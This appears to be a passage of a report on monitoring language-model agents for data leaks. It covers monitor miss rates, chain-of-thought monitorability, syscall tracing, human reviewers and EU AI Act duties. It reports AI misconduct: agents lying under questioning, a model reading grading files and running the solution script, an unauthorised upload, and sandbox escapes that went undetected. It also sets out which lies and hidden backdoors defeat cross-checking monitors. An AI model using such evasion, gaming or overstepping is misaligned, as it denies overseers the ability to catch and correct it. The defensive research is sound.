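The agent controls its answers, so they may add no evidence. If it gives the same answers in leaking and clean jobs, the total variation distance between the two kinds of job doesn't increase, so the best possible monitor doesn't become more accurate. In the experiment, adding the monitor's first question to the record helped a later judge identify agents with a side task, probably in part because the question marked behaviour that had looked suspicious. Adding the agent's answer gave no consistent further benefit, which fits this argument.

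Questioning agents reduced harm even when they lied. When the prompt permitted deception, judges found verifiable fabrications in 27% to 30% of the answers they could assess, yet questioning reduced side-task completion from 53.8% to 32.5%. The effect didn't depend on confessions either. When the researchers told agents to conceal their side task, only 2% to 4% of first answers revealed it, but questioning still reduced completion by 18 percentage points. Shan and colleagues don't identify a single cause. The agents may have thought the monitor had detected them, or the questions may have interrupted their plans.

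Allowing an action because of the agent's answer is riskier. Shan and colleagues point to an earlier protocol, by Kutasov and colleagues, that questioned an agent before deciding whether to allow an action. Persuasive explanations could mislead that protocol.

Questioning also disrupted honest work. Agents with no side task received an average of 9.9 questions under the intensive policy, and their success on the main task fell by 8.8 points. Selective questioning lowered success by at most 3.3 points across the three monitors tested, although these estimates are imprecise.

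Each question came after the action that prompted it. In the key-leaking example, the agent had already sent the key to an outsider along with the first agenda, so the question only stopped it from sending the key again. The company would likewise lose the first batch of records. The researchers also did not train any agents to evade questioning. An agent with more practice could use the questions to learn what the monitor notices.

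### Rules for a designer

These models and experiments support several rules, each of which depends on an assumption the company should check.

| Rule | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Have the agent report the relevant evidence with every request for approval | The agent reports truthfully, and the overseer can understand the report at little cost |
| Reward waiting separately from the task, and more strongly | Training instils that priority, and the overseer stops actions that look harmful |
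| Let the agent add notes to records but not delete anything | The overseer reads the notes, and the full record doesn't confuse her |
| Answer every request, and discourage needless ones | The agent asks more often about harmful actions than about safe ones |
| Ask repeated, specific questions about what the agent has done | The agent reacts like the tested models, and no single action does irreversible harm |
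| Measure again how often the agent waits after changing what either party can see | The agent behaves the same way when nobody is measuring |

The company should not leave it to the agent to decide whether to ask before an irreversible upload. It should block the script until the agent has listed the hosts it will contact and a reviewer has checked that list against data from a channel the agent cannot write to. The reviewer can then use the agent's report to decide where to look, and a false report is evidence against the agent.

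## Measuring what monitors of language-model agents miss

To measure its monitor's miss rate, the company needs jobs in which it already knows what happened. It could create them by planting leaking scripts in a test environment that records every upload, and mixing the jobs that contain these scripts with ordinary ones. The company can then give the same jobs to several versions of the monitor, each with access to different channels, and count the leaks each version misses.

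### Comparing the same jobs with and without a channel

Suppose the company plants leaks in 100 two-batch jobs to find out whether its monitor would benefit from reading the agent's chain of thought. It could proceed as follows:

1. Record every job in full, but keep the record of uploads away from the monitor.
2. Have the monitor score each job twice, once from the log and counter alone and once with the chain of thought as well.
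3. Use clean jobs to set a separate alarm threshold for each version, so that both have the same false-alarm rate, such as 5%.
4. Compare the leaks that each version misses.

Without the chain of thought, the monitor depends on the counter. It can flag every job with two high readings, plus a random 22% of jobs with only one. This rule flags 5% of clean jobs and misses 15% of leaks. The table shows a possible result for the full comparison.

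| | Caught with chain of thought | Missed with chain of thought | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught without it | 83 | 2 | 85 |
| Missed without it | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

Letting the monitor read the agent's reasoning reduces the misses from 15 to 6. The two versions disagree about 13 leaks, of which the monitor caught 11 only with the reasoning and 2 only without it. If the reasoning made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The totals don't show the 2 leaks caught only without the reasoning. The company should look at those jobs, because something in the reasoning may have led the monitor not to raise an alarm.

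Step 3 prevents the common mistake of using the same threshold for both versions. If the company had set it at a leak probability of 50%, the counter version would flag only jobs with two high readings, for 1% false alarms and 19% misses. The other version might have 12% false alarms and 3% misses. The channel would seem to prevent 16 misses per 100 leaks, but part of that improvement would come from raising more alarms.

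Even in a careful comparison, six misses in 100 planted leaks are compatible with a true miss rate of about 2% to 13%, and planted leaks may be easier to spot than leaks an agent would devise itself. Replaying recorded jobs works only for a monitor that does not affect them, so testing a gate requires fresh runs.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call the difference between the two versions "uplift". They want AI developers to publish five indicators, including uplift and the share of harmful behaviour that evades the whole monitoring system. When they audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at least one developer had reported each indicator, but none had reported all five. Most of the published results come from the developers' private tests, so outsiders can rarely reproduce them or compare one developer with another. Shared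 tests would make both easier. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets OpenAI uses to evaluate monitorability, with code for computing its main score.

A monitor's good performance may not be due to the channel under test. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave models factual questions with hints that appealed to an authority. A monitor with access to the models' reasoning correctly identified the cases where a hint had changed the answer. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the test gave no evidence that access to the reasoning had helped.

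The company must also count jobs that no monitor watched. If its monitor covers 80% of jobs and misses 6% of the leaks in them, the company misses about 25% of all leaks. After agents running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity. Davies and Bearman note that the monitor was not running at the time.

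Each time the monitor misses something, someone should check whether the evidence was in the data the monitor received. If it was, the company needs a better monitor; otherwise, it needs another source of evidence.

### Checking the log against the operating system

To find out what a log leaves out, the company needs a second record that does not depend on the agent. The company could list every outside connection in that record and check the log for any sign of each. If 12 of 40 connections left no sign, a monitor that reads only the log could not have reacted to those 12.

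AgentSpy, the tool by Bühler and colleagues, produces such a record. It runs an agent in a small virtual machine and records the system calls made by the agent and every process the agent starts. Programs use system calls to ask the operating system to open a file, start another program or contact a host. For each run, AgentSpy then summarises which commands ran, which files they read or wrote and which hosts they contacted.

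In one test task, an agent had to find the fabricated entries in a bibliography. The agent ran a few lines of code, which appear in its transcript as a single action. The system calls show that this code connected 35 times to Crossref, a database of publications, to look up seven titles. Later the agent ran a script for searching Google Scholar. The transcript contains the command and an error message, and the system calls confirm that the script never contacted any host.

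Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times each with three models: GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. They first checked whether they could use the summaries to distinguish different behaviour. In 92.2% of comparisons, three runs of one task were more alike than the runs in a set that included another task. This test was fairly easy because the other task was always the one whose instructions differed most.

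They then looked for behaviour that ordinary testing misses. In 88 combinations of a task and a model, all three runs passed every test of the final result. Two of the researchers independently read AgentSpy's reports on these combinations and disagreed about only two.

| Finding in at least one of the three runs | Combinations | Share of 88 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity unrelated to the task | 16 | 18% |
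| – unrequested network access | 8 | 9% |
| – reading the files used to grade the task | 6 | 7% |
| – exploring the surrounding system | 5 | 6% |
| Guidance supplied with the task left unused, wholly or partly | 15 | 17% |

The three kinds of unrelated activity overlap. DeepSeek V4 Flash read the grading files in six of its 27 combinations (22%), while the other models did so in none of their 61. In two combinations, DeepSeek V4 Flash ran the benchmark's solution script instead of working out the answer.

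These percentages show how much a test of the final result can miss. Nobody judged the same runs from the transcripts alone, so we don't know how often problems were not visible in the transcripts. The company could measure that by giving one group of reviewers the transcripts and another the system calls. Some of the findings are also harmless. An agent that ignores the supplied guidance may know another way to do the job, although in the bibliography task one such agent used a flawed method that happened to give the right answer.

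For security, AgentSpy applies fixed rules to the system calls, covering reading passwords and keys, changing files outside the agent's workspace, running untrusted programs or gaining extra privileges, and contacting hosts that are not on an approved list. Bühler and colleagues hid malicious scripts in the guidance for five tasks, one for each category of attack. They ran each task five times with the instruction to use the script and five times without it.

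| Attack | Result when the agent carried it out |
|---|---|
| Stealing data | Caught every time |
| Destroying data | Caught every time |
| Disrupting a service | Caught every time |
| Installing malware | Caught every time |
| Creating a backdoor | Missed every time |

The agent carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs, and AgentSpy caught 14 of those 18 attacks, or 78%. This rate depends on the mix of attacks and would be much lower if most of them were backdoors. AgentSpy raised no alarm in the 32 runs without an attack. Even if those runs were independent, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%, and the uncertainty is greater because the runs came from only five tasks.

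The backdoor script added an attacker's address to the project's Git settings, which determine where its code can be sent. The script changed a file inside the permitted workspace and used no network, so it broke none of the rules. The change is already visible at the operating-system level, so closer monitoring there would not help. The overseer would need a rule that treats new addresses as suspicious, which would suit only tasks that have no reason to add one.

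The monitoring did not significantly slow the agents down, but run times varied so much that ten runs with monitoring and ten without could have revealed only a large effect.

System calls also reveal little about why an agent acts. Bühler and colleagues describe a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent already had the correct data but uploaded it to a public website without permission so that its browser tool would have a web address to cite. A network record would show the upload, but it would look much the same if the agent had been stealing the data. To learn an agent's reasons, overseers have mostly turned to its chain of thought.

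### What the chain of thought adds

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers found that, in practical settings, monitors with access to the chain of thought outperformed monitors that saw only actions. Longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. The researchers judged leading models generally, but not perfectly, monitorable.

*How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* compares language-model monitors that see different amounts of an agent's reasoning and actions. In its three test environments, monitors often detected sabotage better with less information, which the paper calls the "less-is-more effect". Extra information never hurts an ideal monitor, so the problem must be how these monitors use it. The company should therefore test each combination of channels instead of assuming that the fullest record is best.

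Li and colleagues found a similar weakness even when the monitor had a reference answer. Three models acted as a jury and assessed another model's analyses of possible security flaws in code. Each juror saw the code, the model's reasoning, its final answer and the reference answer. The jury then labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. It chose the right label for 42% of the analyses by one model, DeepSeek-14B, while always answering "correct" would have been right for 53%. Across analyses by three models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

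In one case, a model argued that null characters in a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury accepted this, but the functions involved all stop at the first null character, so the null characters could not cause an overflow that way. An independent human expert who received the same material as the jury agreed with the researchers' labels moderately well, much better than the jury did. The material was good enough for a skilled reader to judge the arguments, so most of the jury's errors probably reflect a capability gap.

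A chain of thought can also leave out what the monitor is looking for. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) found that monitoring can fail even when the model has to reason in writing to solve the task. The paper tested some researchers' argument that omissions are mainly a danger on easy tasks, and found it too simple. They had reasoned that on an easy task a model settles on an answer internally and then writes a justification, but on a hard task it has to work through the problem in writing, so the text should include the reasons for its answer.

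One of their tasks was to diagnose thyroid disease from a list of symptoms, laboratory results and facts about the patient. To see whether a fact such as the patient's sex influenced the diagnosis, they ran the model many times with the fact and many times without it. Let *p*₁ be the probability of a correct answer with the fact, and *p*₀ the probability without it. If *p*₁ is larger, the share of correct answers that the fact influenced is at least

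(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

For example, if the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact influenced at least 20% of the correct answers, and the reasoning should acknowledge that influence in at least as many. If it does so in only 2% of correct answers, the monitorability score is 2/20, or 0.1 out of a maximum of 1. The calculation gives a rate across many answers and can't identify which individual answers the fact influenced.

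To exclude justifications written after the fact, Bürger and colleagues then kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without written reasoning. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

They explain this by distinguishing four levels at which a model might need to write:

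- **Level 0:** The model may not need written reasoning at all.
- **Level 1:** It needs written reasoning to reach the answer, but the factor of interest can affect the answer separately. For example, a model might have to write out unit conversions for the laboratory results and then take the patient's age into account in a single unwritten step.
- **Level 2:** The factor can't be handled separately from the written reasoning, but it may only tilt steps that are mainly about something else.
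- **Level 3:** The model has to spend many consecutive steps mainly on the factor itself.

The researchers found failures at levels 0, 1 and 2. They expect monitoring to become reliable at level 3 if there are enough such steps, and they think an earlier experiment with almost perfect detection probably tested this level. Even at that level, a model might write about something else while it works on the factor.

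How much the company can learn from the agent's written reasoning therefore depends on how much reasoning the violation takes. An agent may have to write thousands of words to plan a data migration, but choosing an outside host over an internal one could take a single unwritten step. In that case, reasoning that never mentions the choice would be weak evidence that the agent chose well. The agent is more likely to need to write down an elaborate plan to spread uploads over quiet periods. The experiments used open models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families on harmless tasks, so they show that a model can leave an important influence out of its reasoning when it has no evident reason to hide it. They do not measure how often a leading model would omit a plan to leak records.

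### Repeating the measurement when the model changes

A result for one model may not hold for its successor. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before their release, concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties monitoring relies on are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

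According to the institute's figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models do this without being told.

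In another test, the institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what an agent can reach. The monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

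The 45% excludes the 64% of the model's runs in which it refused to try. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The higher figure is more relevant to an overseer worried about an agent that is determined to escape. Both figures include failed escapes in the total, so neither is the share of successful escapes that the monitor missed. Either figure would rise if the model became better at escaping, even if the monitor caught the same share of successful escapes. To separate the model's ability to escape from the monitor's ability to catch it, an evaluator would have to report how many successful escapes the monitor missed.

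OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines where these changes come from. The researchers measured how well models can reason without writing and control what they write. Models that learned to predict text better in their initial training could do more unwritten reasoning, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the chain of thought. Both measurements are imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model that can reason silently may still write everything down. Based on the two together, however, OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

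Developers have begun to acknowledge that their newer models are harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, though it still considers the model's reasoning legible and informative. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra anyway, so disclosure alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

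After each model update, the company should repeat its comparison with the same monitor and the same planted leaks, plus some new ones. If the benefit of reading the reasoning falls from nine extra leaks caught per hundred to three, the reasoning may have become less informative, or the agent's actions may have become easier to judge. The company can tell which by checking whether the monitor now misses more leaks with the reasoning or fewer without it.

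### Measuring human reviewers

Human overseers need testing too, because they can badly misjudge their own performance. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the study of human overseers mentioned earlier, each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect that those tests didn't catch. Participants were warned that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read all the code and run it on their own examples, so they had access to everything they needed to find the defects.

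Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The success rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. Their confidence in the finished code hardly varied, and in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. The next table shows how far they got.

| Step | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
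| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through these steps. They most often failed before they had any useful evidence of a defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five cases, participants produced this kind of evidence but did not see what it meant.

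Time spent and self-rated thoroughness were more informative than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking almost one point more thorough, on average, on the task where they succeeded. Comparing a reviewer's rating with that reviewer's usual rating could therefore help the company decide which approvals to check again. The ratings were less useful for comparing one person with another.

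After three tasks, the participants saw how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, while their average confidence stayed at about 4.1 or 4.2. They made extra checks equally often in both rounds but were better at recognising defects in the second. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Advanced programmers fixed more silent defects than beginners (57% compared with 17%), though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

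A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. If the effect holds for professional reviewers, a company that tests them straight after an incident will overestimate how much they catch on an ordinary day. Planting defects among routine jobs at unpredictable times would give a fairer estimate.

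## Choosing what to observe and what guarantees to require

If a leak leaves no evidence in any of the company's current channels, the company needs a new one. It can often work out whether a new channel will help before paying for it.

### When another monitor adds something

By Mahran's exact criterion, a new monitor widens the combined view of the existing monitors only if it can tell apart some pair of situations that none of them can. Two situations count as different in the combined view if at least one monitor can tell them apart.

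The company has three possible channels: the command log, the network counter and the agent's own account. After each job, the agent briefly states whether the script sent records outside and whether its traffic was high or low. Suppose for now that this account is always true.

| One-batch job | Log | Counter | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, low reading | open, run, close | low | nothing sent, low traffic |
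| Leaking, low reading | open, run, close | low | records sent, low traffic |
| Clean, high reading | open, run, close | high | nothing sent, high traffic |
| Leaking, high reading | open, run, close | high | records sent, high traffic |

The log is the same for all four jobs, so adding it to the counter doesn't help tell them apart, though it would help with jobs in which the agent never ran the script. Adding the account to the counter distinguishes clean jobs from leaking ones. If the account is truthful, it also makes the counter unnecessary.

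The criterion doesn't guarantee that the new distinction matters. A thermometer in the server room would satisfy it by separating warm days from cold ones. The company should ask whether the new channel separates a leaking job from a clean one that looks the same on the present channels.

A second counter with its own random errors adds information because it gives a new reading, while a second display of the same counter adds nothing. Running one language-model judge several times on the same evidence doesn't let it observe anything more. Mahran notes that averaging the votes may still help, which the criterion doesn't cover, but the gain is small when the judge repeats its mistakes. He also cites evidence that leading models make more similar mistakes as they improve. A second kind of record may therefore help more than a second model reading the same log.

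A new monitor can make a test stricter without showing whether an agent that fails is hiding an ability or lacks it. In Mahran's echo test, an evaluator saw the final answers of 20 worked solutions but not whether the reasoning was valid. He adds a second observer that sees only the reasoning, and together the two can tell all 20 solutions apart. An agent that can read the reasoning but hides this by always returning a valid solution now fails on the ten flawed ones, but so does an agent that can't read the reasoning.

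### What the agent can hide in a channel it controls

The agent writes its own account, so the company can't assume that the account is true. Mahran's other result shows which lies could succeed. It makes two assumptions:

- The agent can make the channel it controls show anything, while every other channel still gives its true reading.
- The overseer cross-checks the channels, and accepts a set of readings only if some possible situation would produce all of them.

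The agent can then make the overseer mistake the real situation for another exactly when the two look the same in every channel outside its control and different in the channel it controls. The proof has two parts:

1. The other channels show the truth, so any situation the overseer accepts must match the real one in all of them. Only the controlled channel can make the difference.
2. If a false situation does match in all the other channels, the agent can show the reading that this situation would have produced. Every reading then fits, and the overseer accepts it.

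The next table applies this to a leaking job with a high reading.

| Agent's account | Does a possible job fit all three channels? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing sent, high traffic | Yes, a clean job with a high reading | Accepted |
| Nothing sent, low traffic | No, the counter shows high | Rejected |
| Records sent, low traffic | No, the counter shows high | Rejected |

The company wants to know about the leak, and the agent can lie about that even though it can't lie about the traffic. The company needs a channel that the agent can't influence and that differs between clean and leaking jobs, such as an independent record of contacted hosts like AgentSpy's. If a job leaked, the claim "nothing sent" would then contradict the host record. Studying the account more closely, or asking the agent to explain itself in the same text, won't solve the problem.

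Without cross-checking, the agent can tell more lies undetected. If one team reads the accounts and another reads the counter, and they never compare the two, the agent can also lie about the traffic without being caught.

The agent can also hide more if it can edit a second channel. If leaking scripts left the lock file described earlier, an agent that could edit the log could remove the *delete* command and report that nothing was sent, and the counter would not contradict it. In that case, the company should treat the log and the account as a single controlled channel. Sending records at quiet moments is different, because the counter still works correctly and the agent has only chosen a way of leaking that looks normal.

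The assumption that other channels stay untouched may also fail for a chain of thought. A model produces its reasoning and its answer in one computation, so changing the reasoning to hide something may change the answer too. Mahran points out that this second change can either expose the concealment or make it easier.

Cross-checking in this strict sense accepts any possible account, however unlikely. After ten high readings, "nothing sent" still fits the record, even though the odds of a leak under the original model are about 71 million to 1. The company should therefore also question accounts that fit the other channels but are very improbable.

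### Monitors that do not share what they see

Large organisations often divide monitoring between teams, sometimes because privacy rules prevent them from sharing records. Bollig defines two guarantees for monitors that don't pool their views:

- Detection: whenever the hidden event happens, at least one monitor knows within *D* steps that it has happened.
- Confirmed absence: once *D* steps have passed, and as long as the event hasn't happened, at least one monitor knows that it had not happened up to *D* steps ago.

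Bollig proves that the two guarantees are equivalent for a single monitor. Both hold exactly when every run in which the event happens looks different, *D* steps after the event, from every run in which it never happens.

With several monitors, a system can meet one guarantee without meeting the other. The cases below adapt Bollig's examples to a company with two teams that each see only their own messages.

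| System | Some team detects every leak | Some team can confirm that there was no leak |
|---|---|---|
| Each leak triggers an alert to one of the two teams, and clean jobs trigger none | Yes | No |
| Each clean job sends a receipt to one of the two teams, and leaking jobs send none | No | Yes |
| Every job sends the same notice to both teams | No | No |

In the first system, the team that receives an alert knows about the leak. If neither team receives one, neither can rule out that the other did. In the second system, a team without a receipt can't tell whether the job leaked or the other team has the receipt. In the third, the teams couldn't tell whether the job leaked even if they pooled their records.

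The teams can solve the problem in the first two systems by sharing their conclusions instead of their records. In the first system, a coordinator who hears "no alert" from both teams can conclude that the job was clean. Each team should send this message regularly instead of staying silent when there is no alert, because a broken monitor or a blocked message also produces silence. Otherwise an agent could make a leaking job look clean by blocking one team's messages.

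Bollig notes that polynomial-time algorithms can check both guarantees in advance, provided the company has a model of its system.

### Spending a limited observation budget

A monitor may not be able to read every channel all the time. *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring* (Udupa and Fu, 2026) trains a monitor to choose which sensor to query at each step in order to predict whether a failure will happen within the next *k* steps.

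The training measures uncertainty by entropy. If the probability of a failure is *p*, the entropy in bits is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 bits when the monitor is certain and 1 bit when *p* is 50%. For the company, a 2% probability of a leak has an entropy of 0.14 bits. One low reading reduces this to 0.02 bits. A high reading raises the probability to 15.5%, which is less certain than 2%, so the entropy rises to 0.62 bits. But high readings are rare, so the average entropy after one reading is 0.09 bits, about a third lower than before.

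Udupa and Fu minimise the average entropy over a run plus a constant, α, times the cost of the queries. Training repeats four steps:

1. Simulate runs, using the current policy to choose the sensors.
2. For each record, estimate the present state by filtering. Then project that estimate *k* steps ahead, removing any probability that reaches a failure. What remains is the probability of staying safe.
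3. Calculate the entropy of the prediction and the cost of the queries.
4. Adjust the policy to make cheap and informative sequences of queries more likely.

The simulated experiment used a map of 45 locations. A robot had to visit one laboratory before delivering a chemical to another, while avoiding two moving obstacles. At each step, the monitor could query one of ten sensors or none. Each sensor covered one to four locations and failed to detect something there 15% of the time. The monitor received a penalty of 5 points for keeping the same sensor active, 10 for switching, and none for querying nothing.

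The table gives Brier scores, each the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

| Steps ahead | Random queries | Trained policy | Perfect knowledge of the present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.056 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.188 | 0.080 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 0.193 | 0.094 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 0.201 | 0.126 | 0.092 |
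| 15 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.112 |

The trained policy closed 69% to 75% of the gap between random queries and perfect knowledge, and its query cost was 12% to 15% lower than that of random queries. With a higher α, it still beat random queries at three steps ahead, with a query cost about 73% lower. At 15 steps ahead, most of its remaining error came from future randomness, which no sensor could remove.

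Random querying is an easy baseline to beat, and Udupa and Fu did not compare their policy with a simple fixed schedule. The method also needs a complete model of the system, and the robot and obstacles did not react to the monitor. An agent that learned when the company checks each channel could leak at other times. The company should therefore make some checks at random and keep the schedule where the agent can't read it.

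### Weighing the cost against the gain

Entropy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, but the company can use its own costs instead. As before, let a miss cost 20, wrongly stopping a job 4 and a review 1. Suppose the gate takes its readings from dummy batches, reviewers never make mistakes, and the company always chooses the response with the lowest expected cost. For 1,000 jobs, 20 of them leaking, the expected results are:

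| Readings per job | Reviews | Leaks missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 400 |
| 1 | 116 | 2 | 156 |
| 2 | 26 | 3.8 | 102 |
| 3 | 31 | 0.6 | 46 |

The first reading saves 244 points, far more than either of the others. The second lets slightly more leaks through, because a high and a low reading cancel out, but it saves 90 reviews. With three readings, the total also includes about 4 points for wrongly stopping a clean job.

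If the company already takes three readings, a perfect host record could save at most another 46 points. The record would not be worth having if storing and protecting it cost more than 46 reviews.

That calculation assumes that leaking scripts produce high readings 90% of the time. If the agent can make them look like clean scripts, the same responses lose about 420 points, which is worse than having no counter. In that case, the host record could prevent the entire loss. A company that estimates a channel's value only from past jobs will therefore undervalue channels that the agent can't influence.

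The company can often protect privacy better by recording less. To find a leak, it needs the job number and the hosts the script contacted, but not the contents of each upload. Storing the contents would create a second copy of the customer data, which could also leak. However, a minimal record may be useless for investigating a violation that nobody anticipated. One compromise is to keep detailed records for a short time and for a random sample of jobs, under separate access controls.

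Reviewers' time limits the design too. If the company's reviewers can do only 50 reviews per 1,000 jobs, it can't follow the one-reading rule, which needs 116. Taking a second reading would be better than asking reviewers to work twice as fast, since participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent less time on tasks where they missed a silent defect.

### Requirements the company can test

The company should write down what it expects from the whole oversight system, including the reviewers and the response to an alarm. Each requirement needs a test that could show it isn't being met.

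| Requirement | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stated coverage: a list of violations to detect, the channel that reveals each one, and the share of jobs monitored | Compare a sample of jobs with an independent record | A connection appears in that record but in none of the monitor's channels, or a job ran unmonitored |
| Detection before harm | Plant leaks and count the records that get out before the job stops | The alarm comes after the first upload, or too late for a review |
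| Error bounds for every behaviour the agent could choose | Have people or another agent look for ways to leak, with full knowledge of the monitor | The miss rate exceeds the bound, or the only support for the bound is past runs |
| Channels the agent cannot write to | With the agent's permissions, try to change, delete or delay each record, then submit an account that contradicts it | An edit succeeds, or the contradiction raises no alarm |
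| A safe response to "unknown" | Disconnect a channel in the middle of a job | The job continues as if the verdict were "satisfied", or stops in an unsafe state |
| Retesting when the agent changes | Repeat the planted leaks after any change to its model, instructions, tools or permissions | The latest results are for an old version, or the monitor now misses more |

The requirements should be specific enough that an engineer can try to violate them and people can agree on whether a violation occurred. For example, a requirement could be "No script receives customer records until the gate has checked every host it can contact" rather than "The monitor detects leaks promptly," which is too vague.

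An error bound that holds for every behaviour is the hardest guarantee to establish, because testing can only disprove such a bound. Even if dozens of attempts to leak fail, a different method might succeed every time. No monitor can meet a useful bound if the agent can make a leaking job look exactly like a clean one, so the bound has to come from something that limits the agent, such as a firewall that blocks unlisted hosts.

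The right response to "unknown" depends on how often that verdict occurs. With only the log and the counter, every job ends in "unknown", so a rule to stop those jobs would stop all work, and staff would probably start to ignore the rule. The company could instead run uncertain scripts on records without customer data, or add the host record so that fewer verdicts are unknown.

Retesting should also cover changes to the monitor's surroundings. A new backup server or a different log format can remove evidence even if the agent stays the same.

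### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act legally requires parts of this list, but only for high-risk AI systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, for example, as high-risk. Processing customer records would not by itself make the company's agent high-risk, but using the results for credit decisions could.

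The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, follow the system after its release and monitor its operation. *Article 14* requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, override its output and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

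| Requirement | What Articles 12 and 14 contain |
|---|---|
| Stated coverage | Logging of events relevant to risk, but no test of whether the logs reveal hidden violations |
| Detection before harm | The ability to detect anomalies and intervene, but no time limit |
| Error bounds for every behaviour | Nothing |
| Channels the agent cannot write to | Nothing explicit |
| Safe response to "unknown" | A way to stop the system safely, but no rule on when to use it |
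| Retesting | Logs that help identify substantial modifications, but no schedule of monitoring tests |

Other parts of the Act also matter, such as Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which may bear on error rates and on protecting the logs.

The Act, as quoted in an annotated edition of *Article 12*, defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A routine model update that makes the agent harder to monitor might not meet this definition, so the company should not wait for a substantial modification before retesting.

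For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Under Mahran's criterion, a second reviewer with the same evidence can't close an information gap. That reviewer might still notice something the first missed.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and *Article 26* reproduce the rules on keeping logs. A provider, which develops a high-risk system, and a deployer, which uses it, must each keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Other laws can change that period, including data-protection law in the provider's case. The legal minimum is too short for the company if a leak might stay hidden for longer.

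None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start earlier, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. According to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, they will apply from two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit assessment
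- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The standard for logging and human oversight was still in development.

Those standards might settle some questions the Act leaves open. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. A useful log for the company would also record who approved each script and what evidence that person had.

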